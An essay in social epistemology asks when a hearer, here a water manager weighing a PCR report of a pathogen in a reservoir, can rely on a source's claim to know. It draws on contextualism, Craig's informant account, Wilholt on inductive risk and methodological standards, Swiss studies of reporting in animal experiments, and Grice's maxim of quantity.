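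An assurance, like a promise, makes no exceptions for failure. By contrast, a manufacturer that guarantees its goods against bad workmanship allows that the workmanship may be bad and agrees to fix it. A borrower who promises to repay a loan "unless I can't afford to" has not really promised. Everyone knows that promises and assurances sometimes fail, so it is puzzling that careful people give them and others accept them. Lawlor's solution is that a person who promises relieves the other of all worry by taking care of only some of the things that could go wrong. If a guest promises to come to dinner and an earthquake closes the road, nobody accuses her of breaking her word.

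In Lawlor's main example, Alice sees a large bird above a lake and asks what it is. Ben says he knows it is an osprey because of its white markings. Lawlor takes this to mean that the bird is an osprey and that Ben can rule out all the alternatives. But whether Ben's claim is true depends on the situation he is talking about, which includes this bird and a limited set of alternatives, here a heron, a hawk and a kingfisher. His claim is true if the bird is an osprey and his evidence rules out all three. The white markings do rule them out, so Ben knows the bird is an osprey.

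A hunter might have left a convincing decoy on the lake, with the same white markings. Ben has no evidence against this, but he doesn't need any, because a decoy is not in the set of alternatives he must rule out. If Alice asks whether he knows that the bird is not a decoy, she is asking about a different claim. That claim has its own alternatives, such as a toy or a robot, and Ben's evidence does not eliminate them. Lawlor therefore thinks Ben can know that the bird is an osprey without knowing that it is not a decoy. This is close to Dretske's view of the painted mules, although Lawlor keeps a version, adjusted for changes of situation, of the principle that people know what they deduce from their knowledge.

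An alternative is relevant if a reasonable person considering the situation would want it eliminated before taking herself to know. By this standard, the heron is in the set and the decoy is not. The reasonable person, whom Lawlor borrows from the law, is physically and mentally normal, has a normal knowledge of the world, and weighs evidence impartially, including evidence about which precautions to take. Lawlor claims that the way people give and accept assurances makes sense if they use this standard, not that they ought to use it.

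The standard suits bird identification better than PCR tests. A person with ordinary knowledge of the world would not think to ask whether a DNA extraction kit was contaminated. For a laboratory result, the reasonable person must at least know how such tests go wrong, much as courts compare a surgeon with a competent surgeon rather than a sensible passer-by. The water manager then has to rely on specialists both to tell her which alternatives are reasonable and to rule them out.

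Laboratories rarely write "we know" in their reports, so a reader might wonder whether they are giving assurances at all. John Turri has also challenged Lawlor's distinction between asserting and assuring. He surveyed people about short stories in which a speaker either made a plain statement or added words such as "I assure you", and argued that their answers counted against the distinction. Lawlor answers in *Replies to Leite, Turri, and Gerken* that a plain statement can itself be an assurance, so people may have read both versions of the story in the same way. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, but it means that the manager can't tell from a report's wording whether she has received an assertion or an assurance.

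A reviewer of Lawlor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the distinction is as sharp as she makes it, since anyone who asserts something already takes some responsibility for defending it. Lawlor finds it unnatural to follow "I know" with "but see for yourself", but the reviewer finds this quite natural, particularly for people whose word others tend to discount. If the reviewer is right, a source can claim to know a result and still expect the hearer to check it.

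The central idea still holds despite these objections, because a hearer can ask which alternatives a reasonable person would want eliminated, whether the source has asserted the result or given an assurance. The answer depends on the occasion. In one of Lawlor's examples, a person who has just looked at her watch knows the time, until she reads that the manufacturer has recalled watches of that brand. Her watch may be fine, but she now also has to eliminate the alternative that it is faulty.

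Which errors a source must have ruled out can also depend on the hearer's practical needs. Lawlor compares knowing with being fit. The standard for fitness depends on whether a person wants to climb the stairs or join an elite military unit, but only her pulse, lungs and other physical features determine whether she meets it. Likewise, the stakes for the hearer help determine which errors the source must rule out, but only the source's evidence can rule them out.

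A speaker often doesn't know what her hearers need. For example, the bird above the lake might be the last one a keen birdwatcher wants for her life list. Lawlor thinks the speaker may use her own sense of what is reasonable unless she is told what depends on the answer, so a hearer with unusual needs has to tell her.

### Whose needs set the standard

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) contains the best-known argument for letting the audience's needs decide what a speaker has to check. One could object that the speaker's own needs should decide, since she is the one claiming to know. But Craig argues that people have a concept of knowledge because nobody can find out everything for herself, so they need a way to identify good informants.

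*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) describes the argument as a two-stage model. At the first stage, a small group of people depend on each other for information. A villager at the top of a tree can see whether a tiger is coming, and those on the ground want to know whether to believe him. He is a good informant for them if he is honest, if they can reach and understand him, if they can recognise that he is likely to be right, and if he is as likely to be right as their present needs require. A villager who only wants to know whether to bring in the washing may accept a less reliable lookout than a villager whose children are playing outside would.

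At the second stage, people begin to recommend informants to others. A recommendation is useless if the informant is good enough only for the person recommending him. As recommendations spread to people with different and unknown needs, the standard rises. Craig's end point is an informant so likely to be right that he is "acceptable even to a very demanding inquirer". Kusch and McKenna stress that this is not meant as history. Both kinds of situation still exist, and people move between them every day.

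Craig's argument applies directly to published results. A laboratory that tells a colleague what it found can adjust its checks to what he wants to know, but it doesn't know who will use a result it publishes. Craig's argument therefore gives readers a reason to expect checks that the laboratory did not need for its own purposes, although how far possible harm should influence a laboratory's standards also involves value judgements.

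Henderson (2009), in *Motivated contextualism*, applies a similar idea to particular communities. On his view, to say that someone knows something is to certify her as a good source for an implied audience. He compares this to gatekeeping. A group of anglers who exchange tips about a lake may accept sources that a water company would reject. But some expert communities produce results that people in general use, and their gatekeepers have to apply high standards that hardly change from one conversation to another.

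Henderson also considers how an expert community can certify a source for people outside it. An expert who certifies a source may mean that it meets the experts' own general standard, or may have worked out that its evidence is good enough for the outsiders' purpose. The difference matters to the water manager because a microbiologist who calls a result "good enough" may mean good enough to publish or good enough to justify closing a reservoir.

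A standard that depends on the audience can become impossible to meet. If anyone may use a result, someone will have reason to worry about almost any error, and if that person sets the standard, no laboratory would count as knowing anything. In *Gate-Keeping Contextualism* (2012), Henderson acknowledges that his earlier version of the view allowed a kind of scepticism that would severely hinder people's efforts to learn from each other, and he looks for ways to avoid it.

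In *‘Knowledge’ ascriptions, social roles and semantics*, McKenna uses Michael Hannon's notion of "default relevant" alternatives to describe a fairly stable range of possibilities that a whole community has settled on. The range reflects the projects its members usually have, not the needs of whichever member worries most about error. McKenna assumes that people in ordinary situations can often rule out these alternatives, since it would be strange for a community to settle on a standard that almost nobody could meet. A shared standard is one way to let a hearer use a stranger's claim to know without first asking why the stranger wanted the information.

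### Why Craig's story may not support contextualism

Henderson, Hannon and others have used Craig's account to argue for contextualism. McKenna illustrates their usual argument with a man who has good but not conclusive evidence that Isla was at a party last night. He will happily tell a friend over lunch that he knows where she was, but he won't offer to be a witness for the police. The argument is that the requirements for a good informant change with the situation, so the requirements for knowledge must change too.

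McKenna objects that this fits only the first stage of Craig's story. At the second stage, a good informant is someone likely enough to be right to meet the whole community's needs. Those needs are the same at lunch as at the police station, so the second stage seems to support a single standard. What people use a word for can also differ from what it means. A referee who writes only that Smith has good handwriting may be trying to stop Smith from getting the job, but "good handwriting" doesn't mean "unsuitable". Even if people use "knows" to pick out good informants, it takes further argument to show that its meaning varies with their needs.

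McKenna nevertheless defends a limited form of contextualism, in which the standard can rise above the community's default but never fall below it. He argues for this by comparing two mistakes. If someone with little at stake says that a source knows when it has not ruled out the default alternatives, a stranger who overhears may rely on the source and come to harm, whereas if someone with a great deal at stake denies that a source knows, the stranger at worst misses something useful. On the gap between use and meaning, McKenna replies that a community's long-term use of a word shapes what it means, however one referee uses it on one occasion.

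The comparison is persuasive for positive claims that strangers might act on, but McKenna probably underestimates the harm of a denial. If an official announces that nobody knows whether a reservoir is contaminated, people may go on drinking from it. A denial withholds the result, as McKenna says, but it can also lead people to think a good result is worthless.

### A student's result and a city's water

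Suppose a student is surveying which microbes occur in forty reservoirs. She tests one bottle from each by PCR. She includes a blank, but adds it after extraction, so it could not reveal a contaminated extraction kit. One city's reservoir tests positive for a pathogen. A single false positive among forty reservoirs would hardly change her conclusions, and she writes in her dissertation that this reservoir contains the pathogen, which is true. The city's water manager reads the dissertation and has to decide whether to shut off the water.

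McKenna discusses a standard example with the same structure. Hannah must deposit a cheque at her bank by Saturday to cover an important payment. She telephones Bill, who has no such worry, and he tells her the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Hannah concludes that Bill doesn't know it will be open this Saturday, because banks sometimes change their hours. Contextualists say she is right because she is the one speaking, so her needs set the standard.

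Subject-sensitive invariantists disagree. They hold that "know" means the same whoever says it, but that whether a person knows can depend on what is at stake for that person. Little is at stake for Bill, so on their view he knows. Jason Stanley says Hannah goes wrong because she projects her situation onto Bill and asks whether he would know if he were in her place. McKenna replies that, on this explanation, people go wrong when they use "know" to judge informants, which is the word's purpose.

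On the subject-sensitive view, the student may know that the reservoir contains the pathogen although the manager, with the same evidence, would not. John MacFarlane argued in 2005 that this leads to what he called knowledge laundering. To apply his argument to the reservoir case, suppose the city's own staff had run the test, with the same late blank. The manager reads their data but does not know that the pathogen is there, because so much depends on her decision. She passes the data to the student, who has little at stake. The student concludes that the pathogen is there, knows it, and tells the manager. If a hearer can acquire knowledge by believing a speaker who has it, the manager now knows that the pathogen is there, although nobody has run another test.

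A subject-sensitive invariantist could deny that testimony transmits knowledge when more is at stake for the hearer than for the speaker. Piñeros, in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*, argues instead that critics misstate the transmission principles. The faulty versions would cause problems for any view of knowledge, he says, and the correct ones do not allow laundering. The father who would have told the grandmother that the boy was well, whether or not it was true, independently supports part of this argument, because the case shows that a speaker's knowledge is not always enough for a hearer to learn from him.

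One possible amendment is that a hearer acquires knowledge only if the speaker's evidence would also satisfy the hearer's standard. The manager could then learn nothing new by sending her data through the student. But she could no longer rely on a result just because the student knows it, and would have to find out whether the student's checks would be good enough for the city.

Contextualists avoid this form of laundering because, on their view, the manager applies one standard to everybody. When she talks to the mayor, she can truly say that neither she nor the student knows. But contextualists have a different problem with testimony, which Kusch and McKenna take from John Hawthorne. Suppose someone hears that Isla said that Morven knows the bank is open. If "knows" depends on Isla's standard, the hearer can't make much use of the report without knowing that standard. Similarly, she learns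 little from hearing that somebody said "I am tired" if she doesn't know who said it.

MacFarlane's own solution is relativism, on which people should judge every claim to know by the standard that applies when they assess it, not by the standard of the person who made it. He thinks this is easier because they don't have to remember a standard for each claim. Kusch and McKenna suggest that a contextualist could reply that remembering the standard is worth the effort, because it lets people see when a source is not good enough for a more demanding purpose. Neither proposal saves the manager much work when the student hasn't said what was checked, because she needs to know what the student ruled out to assess the claim by the city's standard, and she needs roughly the same information to discover which standard the student was using.

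Strict invariantists apply the same standard for knowledge to everybody and say that the stakes affect only what it is proper to say. On this view, whether the student knows does not depend on whether her claim is used in the dissertation or in the mayor's office. McKenna objects that someone facing a very serious decision could then truly say that a source knows, even though the source was not good enough to rely on. A strict invariantist can accept this and say that knowledge is sometimes not enough for action. The manager would then have to decide whether the student knows and, if she does, whether her knowledge is enough to act on.

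Lawlor would have the manager tell the student what depends on the result, but the student finished her dissertation before the manager had any reason to speak. She gave her assurance, if it was one, with only the survey in mind, and for that purpose she reasonably didn't mention the extraction kit. In a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, Lawlor claims that speakers who are fully aware of such a difference in purpose will refuse to let the earlier claim play any role in their own conversation. The reviewer thinks this is more plausible of philosophers than of people in general. It seems optimistic about officials, who may find a published result convenient and may not notice that its author had a different purpose.

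The manager may also need to know whether any of the pathogen's cells are alive, which the student never claimed. PCR can detect DNA from dead cells as well as living ones. This may not matter for a survey of where the pathogen has been, but to close a reservoir because the water is dangerous, the manager needs evidence that some of the cells are alive. On Lawlor's account, each claim has its own alternatives, so the student's evidence could rule out every alternative to the pathogen's DNA being present without ruling out that all the cells were dead. A blank could not rule that out, wherever the student added it.

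### Working rules for the hearer

A hearer who follows Lewis should ask which errors she and the people she is talking to cannot properly ignore, and count the result as known only if the source has ruled out all of them. If she prefers Lawlor's account, she should ask which errors a reasonable person would have wanted ruled out, given the needs the source knew about. She should get a new assurance for any needs she never mentioned.

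Craig's end point gives a stricter rule, that the hearer should expect the checks a very demanding user would want, whatever she needs the result for. On Henderson's view, she should find out which community the source was serving and whether its needs were like hers. McKenna would have her start with the community's default list of errors and add to it when her own situation is unusually pressing, but never shorten it. A subject-sensitive invariantist needs one list of the errors the source had to rule out in order to know and another of the errors the hearer needs ruled out, because the first may be shorter.

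The rules differ when someone suggests a new possible error. If the mayor mentions sabotage, Lewis's Rule of Attention requires the manager to stop saying that the laboratory knows. Under Lawlor's rule, she can keep saying so unless there is some reason to take sabotage seriously, such as a threat or a broken seal. Lawlor's rule is better here because the mayor's remark has not made sabotage more likely.

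They also disagree about hearers who have little at stake. On the subject-sensitive view, an angler who is merely curious about the reservoir might accept the student's result. McKenna would still expect the default checks, because the angler may repeat the result to someone who drinks the water.

The rules disagree less about the manager's decision. Contamination from extraction kits is a documented error, a great deal depends on the result, and the student's late blank could not have detected such contamination. All of these rules, except perhaps the strict invariantist's, give the manager grounds to deny that she knows enough to shut off the water on this result alone. They differ more over whether the student was wrong to write that the reservoir contains the pathogen. By Craig's most demanding standard, the student claimed too much, because she could not know who would read it. On the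 subject-sensitive view, the student knew what she wrote, and the manager would be mistaken to treat a survey result as a reason to cut off a city's water.

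## Judging whether the source made the checks

The water manager has decided that a laboratory should rule out contaminated extraction kits before she shuts off a city's water because of its result. She was not there when the technicians ran the test, so she can judge whether they ruled this out only from indirect evidence, such as who works at the laboratory, how often its results have held up, which rules it follows and who enforces them.

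### What an adult already knows about speakers

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that this kind of evidence is plentiful. She opposes the non-reductionist view that hearers have a default right to believe speakers. She says that anyone who has mastered a language knows too much about how speakers go wrong to want to believe them by default. For science, she draws the more modest conclusion that such a right would make almost no difference to what adult hearers should believe, because they have so much evidence for and against most speakers. They don't need to have met a speaker, because the speaker's job and subject are evidence too. The manager has never met the technician who tested her water, but she knows that he tests water for a living. She would have less reason to believe him if he told her how the microbe got into the reservoir.

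As a first approximation, Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if it would be true were she to make it. Trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker. If a second laboratory also found the pathogen, the manager could be confident that the first report was true, but she would learn little from one correct result about whether the first laboratory had run a blank. She would learn more from a long series of correct results, and Fricker counts such a record as evidence of trustworthiness.

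However, most of the manager's evidence is itself testimony. Scientists have the same problem when they rely on each other. Baghramian writes in *Trust in Science* that scientists who cannot inspect a colleague's work assume that well-regarded journals, institutes and co-authors are reliable, that peer review works, that established procedures are sound, and that someone could in principle reproduce the result. A scientist will have learned most of this from other people.

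Fricker concedes that nobody could confirm that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony, but as a local reductionist she doesn't require anyone to do so. The manager may use what other people have told her about the laboratory, as long as she doesn't assume what she is trying to show. In a later chapter, *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, Fricker adds that people have to learn by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances.

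Testimony from others that a laboratory is careful is useful only if it is independent of the laboratory. An accreditation certificate is good evidence of careful work if an inspector watched the technicians run their blanks. It is much weaker if the inspector read the laboratory's manual and took the director's word that the staff followed it. A colleague may think well of the laboratory only because it has never admitted a mistake to him. A manager might then count three recommendations when all three rest on the laboratory's own account of itself.

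### When the source is a group

Often there is no single speaker whose character the hearer could assess. Wilholt (2015) reports in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* that the average number of authors on a paper in the United States rose sharply in the twenty years up to 2010, from 3.7 to 6.0 in the medical sciences, from 4.5 to 10.1 in physics and from 3.1 to 13.8 in astronomy. One article about a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, lists 2,926 authors.

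According to Wilholt, a research group's trustworthiness depends on more than the trustworthiness of its members, and it can exceed that of the best of them. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Research groups seldom vote, though. Their members know different things, and the quality of the result depends on how they share information, whether they criticise each other and how they maintain trust within the group.

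A manager who knows only that two technicians are careful does not know whether either of them made a check. Suppose the technician who extracts the DNA assumes that his colleague will add a blank, and she assumes that he already has. The run then has no blank, even though both are careful. A laboratory with more forgetful staff might do better if it made someone tick a box for every batch, though the staff would still need to be honest, since they could tick the box without running the blank.

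Research groups are hard to judge from outside for two further reasons. Many work at several sites, so the reputation of one institution covers only part of the work, and many exist for a single study, so they have no track record. Even the researchers in a large clinical trial may not understand its whole organisation, just as many of Hardwig's physicists could not have explained how a given number came to be in their own paper. Wilholt thinks judging a collaboration is hard for other scientists and usually too hard for anyone else, which helps to explain why people trust a field as a whole instead.

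### Why a method has no single reliability

Wilholt also argues that trust in the field is more than a convenient shortcut. In his view, a hearer cannot easily replace it by finding out how reliable the source's method is, because a method can go wrong in two ways. It can give a false positive, reporting something that is not so, or a false negative, missing something that is. The reliability of its positive results is the proportion of them that are true, and the reliability of its negative results is defined the same way.

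Either kind of reliability is easy to achieve by itself. Someone who calls a tree an oak only when it has acorns will rarely be wrong when she does, but she will miss every oak in winter. If she instead calls every tree without fir cones an oak, she will be right whenever she says a tree is not an oak, but many of the trees she calls oaks will be something else.

Combining the two into an overall reliability, the proportion of all results that are true, is a mistake. Wilholt shows why by imagining that everyone in Germany takes a rapid HIV test. He assumes that 40,000 of the country's 80 million people carry the virus. The test detects every carrier and correctly gives a negative result to 99.7% of everyone else. He compares it with a fictitious "test" that always gives a negative result.

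| | Rapid HIV test | "Test" that always says no |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carriers with a positive result | 40,000 | 0 |
| Carriers with a negative result | 0 | 40,000 |
| Non-carriers with a positive result | 239,880 | 0 |
| Non-carriers with a negative result | 79,720,120 | 79,960,000 |
| False results | 239,880 | 40,000 |
| Overall reliability | 0.9970 | 0.9995 |

The fictitious test has the higher overall reliability, although it cannot identify any carriers. Its reliability is higher because the virus is so rare that the real test's small error rate among healthy people produces about six false positives for every carrier. Yet the real test narrows the search from 80 million people to fewer than 280,000 without missing anyone who has the virus.

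Track records can mislead the manager in the same way. If one reservoir in a thousand holds the pathogen, a laboratory that never reports it will be right 99.9% of the time. She needs separate figures for how often the laboratory's positive and negative results turned out to be right.

Both figures together are not enough, because many investigations end without a result. Wilholt calls a method's third quality its power, the rate at which it produces definite results for a given amount of effort. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists.) In many fields, researchers call a finding statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If they lowered the limit to 1%, the findings that passed would be more reliable, but there would be far fewer of them. Similarly, large trials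 that assign patients to treatments at random may be more reliable than records of ordinary medical practice, but the records yield more results for the same money.

With a fixed amount of effort, improving one of the three qualities usually worsens another. Wilholt calls the balance between them a method's distribution of inductive risks, where an inductive risk is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion, or none, from the evidence. Aiming for the truth isn't enough to determine the right balance, because a false alarm, a missed pathogen and a month without an answer all fall short of that aim. Someone has to judge how much harm each would do and how much a correct answer is worth. In the reservoir case, facts about PCR can't determine how to weigh a needless shutdown against an outbreak of disease.

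### Trusting whoever set the standard

Research communities, rather than individual researchers, usually strike this balance by setting methodological standards, which are rules about which checks a result must pass. The 5% limit is one such standard. Another, from toxicology, is that an animal experiment should include a positive control, a group given something known to have an effect, to show that the experiment can detect an effect.

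Wilholt shows how a rule that doesn't mention values can still change which mistakes researchers are likely to make. German plant biotechnologists proposed that every study of whether genetically modified organisms harm their surroundings should start from a hypothesis about how they might cause harm. Researchers who follow this rule are less likely to mistake a chance pattern in their data for harm, but more likely to miss a real harm that nobody had thought of. Whether the rule is good depends partly on which mistake is worse.

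On Wilholt's account, scientists need shared standards because they rely on each other's results. If each scientist decided for herself how to balance the risks of different errors, readers would have to guess her balance before they could tell how far to trust her results. Within limits, it matters more that everyone applies the same standard than which standard it is, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. But Wilholt calls the standards only partly conventional, because they also reflect the community's rough agreement about how serious the errors usually are.

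When the manager believes the laboratory, she is also trusting whoever decided how many blanks a run needs and how faint a signal can count as positive. That may have been a professional committee, a single journal editor, or even a programmer who chose the default settings of some statistical software. She does not have to share their values. If she knows that they tolerate false alarms more readily than she does, she can allow for this when she reads a positive result.

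Rules can also leave gaps, such as requiring a blank without saying what to do if it shows a very faint signal. A technician might repeat the run or dismiss the signal as noise, depending on how much he cares about avoiding an unnecessary shutoff of a city's water. Wilholt (2013) concludes in *Epistemic Trust in Science* that fully trusting a source includes relying on it to have the right attitude to the possible consequences of its work.

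Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists do not need social values to decide when they have enough evidence. They point out that a significance threshold settles only whether some data show a real difference. Scientists accept a broader claim later, after several methods have ruled out the alternative explanations. This may well be how a science reaches agreement over many years, but the manager has one result from one method and must decide this week. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would call hers a practical decision, separate from the scientific one. Even so, the laboratory had to choose a cut-off before it could send her any result, and that choice affects how often she gets a false alarm.

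### Standards that everyone follows and that do not work

A laboratory can follow every rule of its community and still make a mistake that a better rule would have prevented. In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Ohnesorge (2020) thinks Wilholt's account makes it hard to criticise the existing rule in such a case, because Wilholt justifies standards by their usefulness for coordination, and a bad standard can coordinate people as well as a good one.

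Ohnesorge's main example, which he takes from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, is phase 1 drug trials, the first stage of testing a drug on people. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of the results unpublished. Without those results, which would help predict the harms of similar drugs, researchers underestimate how likely a new drug is to be harmful. The field's rules allow companies to withhold the results. Ohnesorge argues that requiring publication would make trials better at detecting harms and no worse at detecting benefits. He therefore rejects Wilholt's claim that every choice of method involves a trade-off.

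Wilholt could answer that his trade-offs apply to a fixed amount of data and effort, and that publication gives researchers more data. This defends the theory reasonably well, but it does not help a hearer much. The companies have already done the trials and could publish the results with little extra effort, so anyone who trusts the present standard is trusting one that the field could easily improve.

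Ohnesorge compares methodological standards with early thermometers. Physicists wanted a substance that expands evenly as it warms, but they could not check this without already having a thermometer. They had to choose mercury, air or alcohol more or less by convention and test the substances against each other afterwards. He thinks a research community may adopt a standard in the same provisional way, as long as it later tests how well the standard works.

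Both philosophers discuss studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Government-funded studies found that it caused cancer, while industry-funded studies that suggested it was safe used a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen, which broke the toxicologists' own standards. Ohnesorge points out that if all toxicologists had used insensitive rats, the studies would have been just as bad without breaking any rule. A positive control would probably have revealed the problem, because rats given a substance known to act like oestrogen would not have responded.

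Similarly, in the reservoir case, if every water laboratory added its blanks after extraction, the manager could confirm that hers had followed the standard and still have no protection against contaminated kits. She needs to know both that the laboratory followed its standard and that the standard can detect the error she is worried about.

### Standards for readers nobody has met

A community that sets a standard also has to consider who will use the results. Henderson's gatekeepers certify sources for an audience they can imagine, but published results reach people the researchers know nothing about. *Public Trust in Science* (Boulicault and Schroeder, 2021) describes the philosopher Stephen John's proposal for dealing with this problem.

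Suppose a scientist reports that an insecticide reduces wild bee populations. She thinks losing the bees would be a catastrophe, so she is willing to report it when she is 90% sure. A reader who worries more about poor harvests might want near certainty before giving up an effective insecticide. He could reasonably refuse to believe her, even though he accepts that she knows far more about bees.

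John thinks scientists should not adjust their standards in this way when they speak to the public. They cannot suit every reader, and few readers have the time or knowledge to work out which standard a scientist used. He recommends one fixed, high standard for everybody. If scientists announce only what meets a stricter standard than almost any reader would set, readers can believe them without investigating. In the reservoir case, the manager would not have to find out how much certainty the laboratory required before reporting the pathogen.

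Reporting only well-supported results withholds information from people who would have acted on weaker evidence. Ohnesorge describes an example that John himself has used in a different argument. In its fourth report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet because it had excluded a study that had not yet passed peer review. A coastal planner who would have used a rough estimate did not get one. Likewise, if laboratories reported pathogens only when they were nearly certain, the manager could rely on their positive reports, but hearing nothing would give her little assurance that the water was safe.

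Schroeder proposes using democratic procedures to decide which values scientists should work from. He argues that people have no reason to trust results based on a fixed standard if the values behind it have nothing to do with their own. His proposal seems better suited than John's to cases where false alarms and missed dangers are both serious, because requiring strong evidence before announcing a danger means accepting weaker evidence for leaving people exposed to it. Under either proposal, though, a reader who knows the standard still has to judge whether the scientists followed it.

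### What Swiss officials and researchers took on trust

Research on animal experiments offers some evidence of how well people make this judgement. Swiss authorities license each experiment after weighing the harm to the animals against the knowledge it should produce. A badly designed experiment produces little knowledge, so they need some reason to think the researchers will guard against bias.

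Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, examined 1,277 applications that the authorities had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They looked for seven standard measures against bias. Researchers should assign treatments to animals at random, and whoever places the animals in groups should not know which group comes next. The person who assesses the results should not know which animals had the treatment (blinding). Researchers should also calculate how many animals they need and decide in advance which animals to include, which outcome matters most and how to analyse the data.

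On average, the applications described fewer than one of the seven measures, and 56% described none, even though a measure counted if it appeared in only one of an application's experiments. The application form asked for the main outcome, the sample size calculation and the analysis plan. If officials had enforced only those questions, every application would have described at least three measures. Vogt and colleagues conclude that approval rests on "implicit confidence rather than explicit evidence of scientific rigor".

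Most private-sector applications had not been through peer review, and journals were hardly stricter, which weakens any reply the officials could make that judging scientific quality is a job for other scientists. Of 50 papers that came out of the approved experiments, 23 described none of the measures, and none of the 50 described a calculation of how many animals the researchers needed. Papers in journals that had endorsed the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a report of animal research should include, did not score significantly higher than the others. Papers in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles, tended to describe fewer measures. Fifty papers is a small sample, but these results count against relying on a journal's reputation as a sign that someone has looked at the checks.

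Vogt and colleagues counted what researchers wrote, but researchers can blind an experiment without reporting it. The sample also contained only approved applications, so it cannot show whether the officials rejected worse ones.

*The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* (Reichlin, Vogt and Würbel, 2016) describes a survey sent to all 1,891 researchers registered as taking part in animal experiments in Switzerland. The analysis covers the 302 complete replies, in which researchers said which measures they normally used and which they had reported in full in their latest paper. Because one question was badly worded, these answers can't be compared for one measure, which was hiding the next group assignment. The results for the other six measures appear below, beside the figures for the applications.

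| Measure | Described in applications (Vogt and colleagues) | Researchers say they use it (Reichlin and colleagues) | Researchers say their latest paper reported it (Reichlin and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random assignment | 13% | 86% | 44% |
| Blinded assessment | 3% | 47% | 27% |
| Calculation of numbers | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Rules for including animals | 11% | 84% | 45% |
| Main outcome | 18% | 90% | 78% |
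| Analysis plan | 2% | 82% | 71% |

If the replies are even roughly accurate, researchers make many more checks than they report. The most common reason they gave for leaving a measure out was that reporting it was unnecessary. Others said that reporting it was not usual in their field or that they had not thought to do so. One researcher said in an interview that some things are self-evident.

The middle column probably overstates what happens in laboratories, however, partly because it includes people who answered that their use of a measure "depends". The researchers also seem to have exaggerated what their papers reported, which others can check. While 18% said that their latest paper reported a sample size calculation, reviews of published animal research found one in about 0.5% of papers, and Vogt's team found none in its 50 papers. The comparison is rough because these are different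 sets of papers, but it suggests that the researchers' claims about work that others can't see are also too favourable.

Another possibility is that unusually careful researchers were more likely to answer. Reichlin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, because people who abandoned the survey partway reported using about as many measures as those who finished it. This is weak evidence, since 72% of the researchers returned nothing and may differ from both groups. Reichlin's team concludes that the true rates lie between what researchers publish and what they claim. For random assignment, the true rate could be anywhere from 27%, the average in published reviews, to 86%. Nobody in either study watched an experiment or compared a paper with laboratory records, though others have compared reports of clinical trials with their protocols.

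The survey also asked which measures work against which biases. Except for publication bias, where studies with disappointing results never appear, the researchers showed no clear preference for effective measures over ineffective ones. So a scientist who says her team guarded against bias may be sincere but have used the wrong safeguard. Formal certification was not much of a guide either, because researchers at certified institutions reported using only slightly more of the measures than those elsewhere, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

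A standard can be published without being widely known or followed, as the ARRIVE guidelines show. More than half of the researchers had never heard of them. Even among the 79 whose latest paper had appeared in a journal that endorsed the guidelines, 40 had never heard of them. Researchers who knew the guidelines reported using more of the measures, though careful researchers may be more likely to read guidelines. Reichlin and colleagues suspect that people ignore the guidelines because journals do not enforce them. They mention that the quality of studies in the medical journal *Stroke* rose after the journal introduced a checklist for authors. If the water manager learns that her laboratory has adopted a standard for running blanks, she should also find out whether anyone sends a result back when the blank is missing.

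## What to infer when a report is silent about a check

The reservoir report doesn't mention a blank, and the manager can think of four reasons why. The laboratory may run one every day and consider it too ordinary to write down. The technician may have run one and forgotten to report it. He may not have run one at all. Or he may have run one that came up positive, and somebody left it out. If he ran a blank and it was clean, the result has all the support she hoped for, even though the report omits it. If he didn't run one, the result lacks that support. A positive blank would be worse than none, because it would be evidence that the kits were contaminated.

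### Two readings of one maxim

People often draw conclusions from what others leave out. The best-known explanation of how they do it comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Similarly, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

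eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example in which Aya asks Bo whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo replies that Raj fed the cat, and Aya infers that Raj did not clean the litterbox. If he had, a cooperative Bo would have mentioned it. The manager could reason in the same way about her report. Contamination is an obvious worry with a positive PCR result, and a clean blank would have eased it, so a helpful laboratory with a clean blank would have told her. She concludes that it didn't have one.

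The other half of the maxim supports the opposite conclusion. If every competent laboratory runs blanks, mentioning one is like handing over six screws when four are needed. Grice points out that extra information can mislead, because hearers may look for a reason it was included. In another of his examples, someone asks how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Most bank employees haven't been to prison, so the listener wonders what is wrong with this one. The manager would worry in the same way if the laboratory assured her that none of its staff had forged the reading. On this reading, the laboratory didn't mention a blank because it expected her to assume it had run one.

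Grice was not sure that he needed the second half of the maxim, since giving too much information might only waste time, and a separate maxim of relevance might already rule it out. Dropping the second half wouldn't help the manager choose between the readings, because mentioning a check that everybody takes for granted would still be irrelevant.

Bo's answer is easy to interpret because Aya had asked about the litterbox, so both of them knew what information she needed. The laboratory was answering a broader question, whether the reservoir holds the pathogen, and its usual readers may know that blanks are routine. Grice admits that treating conversation as a shared task, like two people repairing a car, does not fit letter writing very well. A laboratory report is more like a letter, because its writer cannot see which parts puzzle the reader, and the reader cannot interrupt. To choose between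 the readings, the reader needs to know how often laboratories that run a blank mention it, and she cannot learn that from the maxim.

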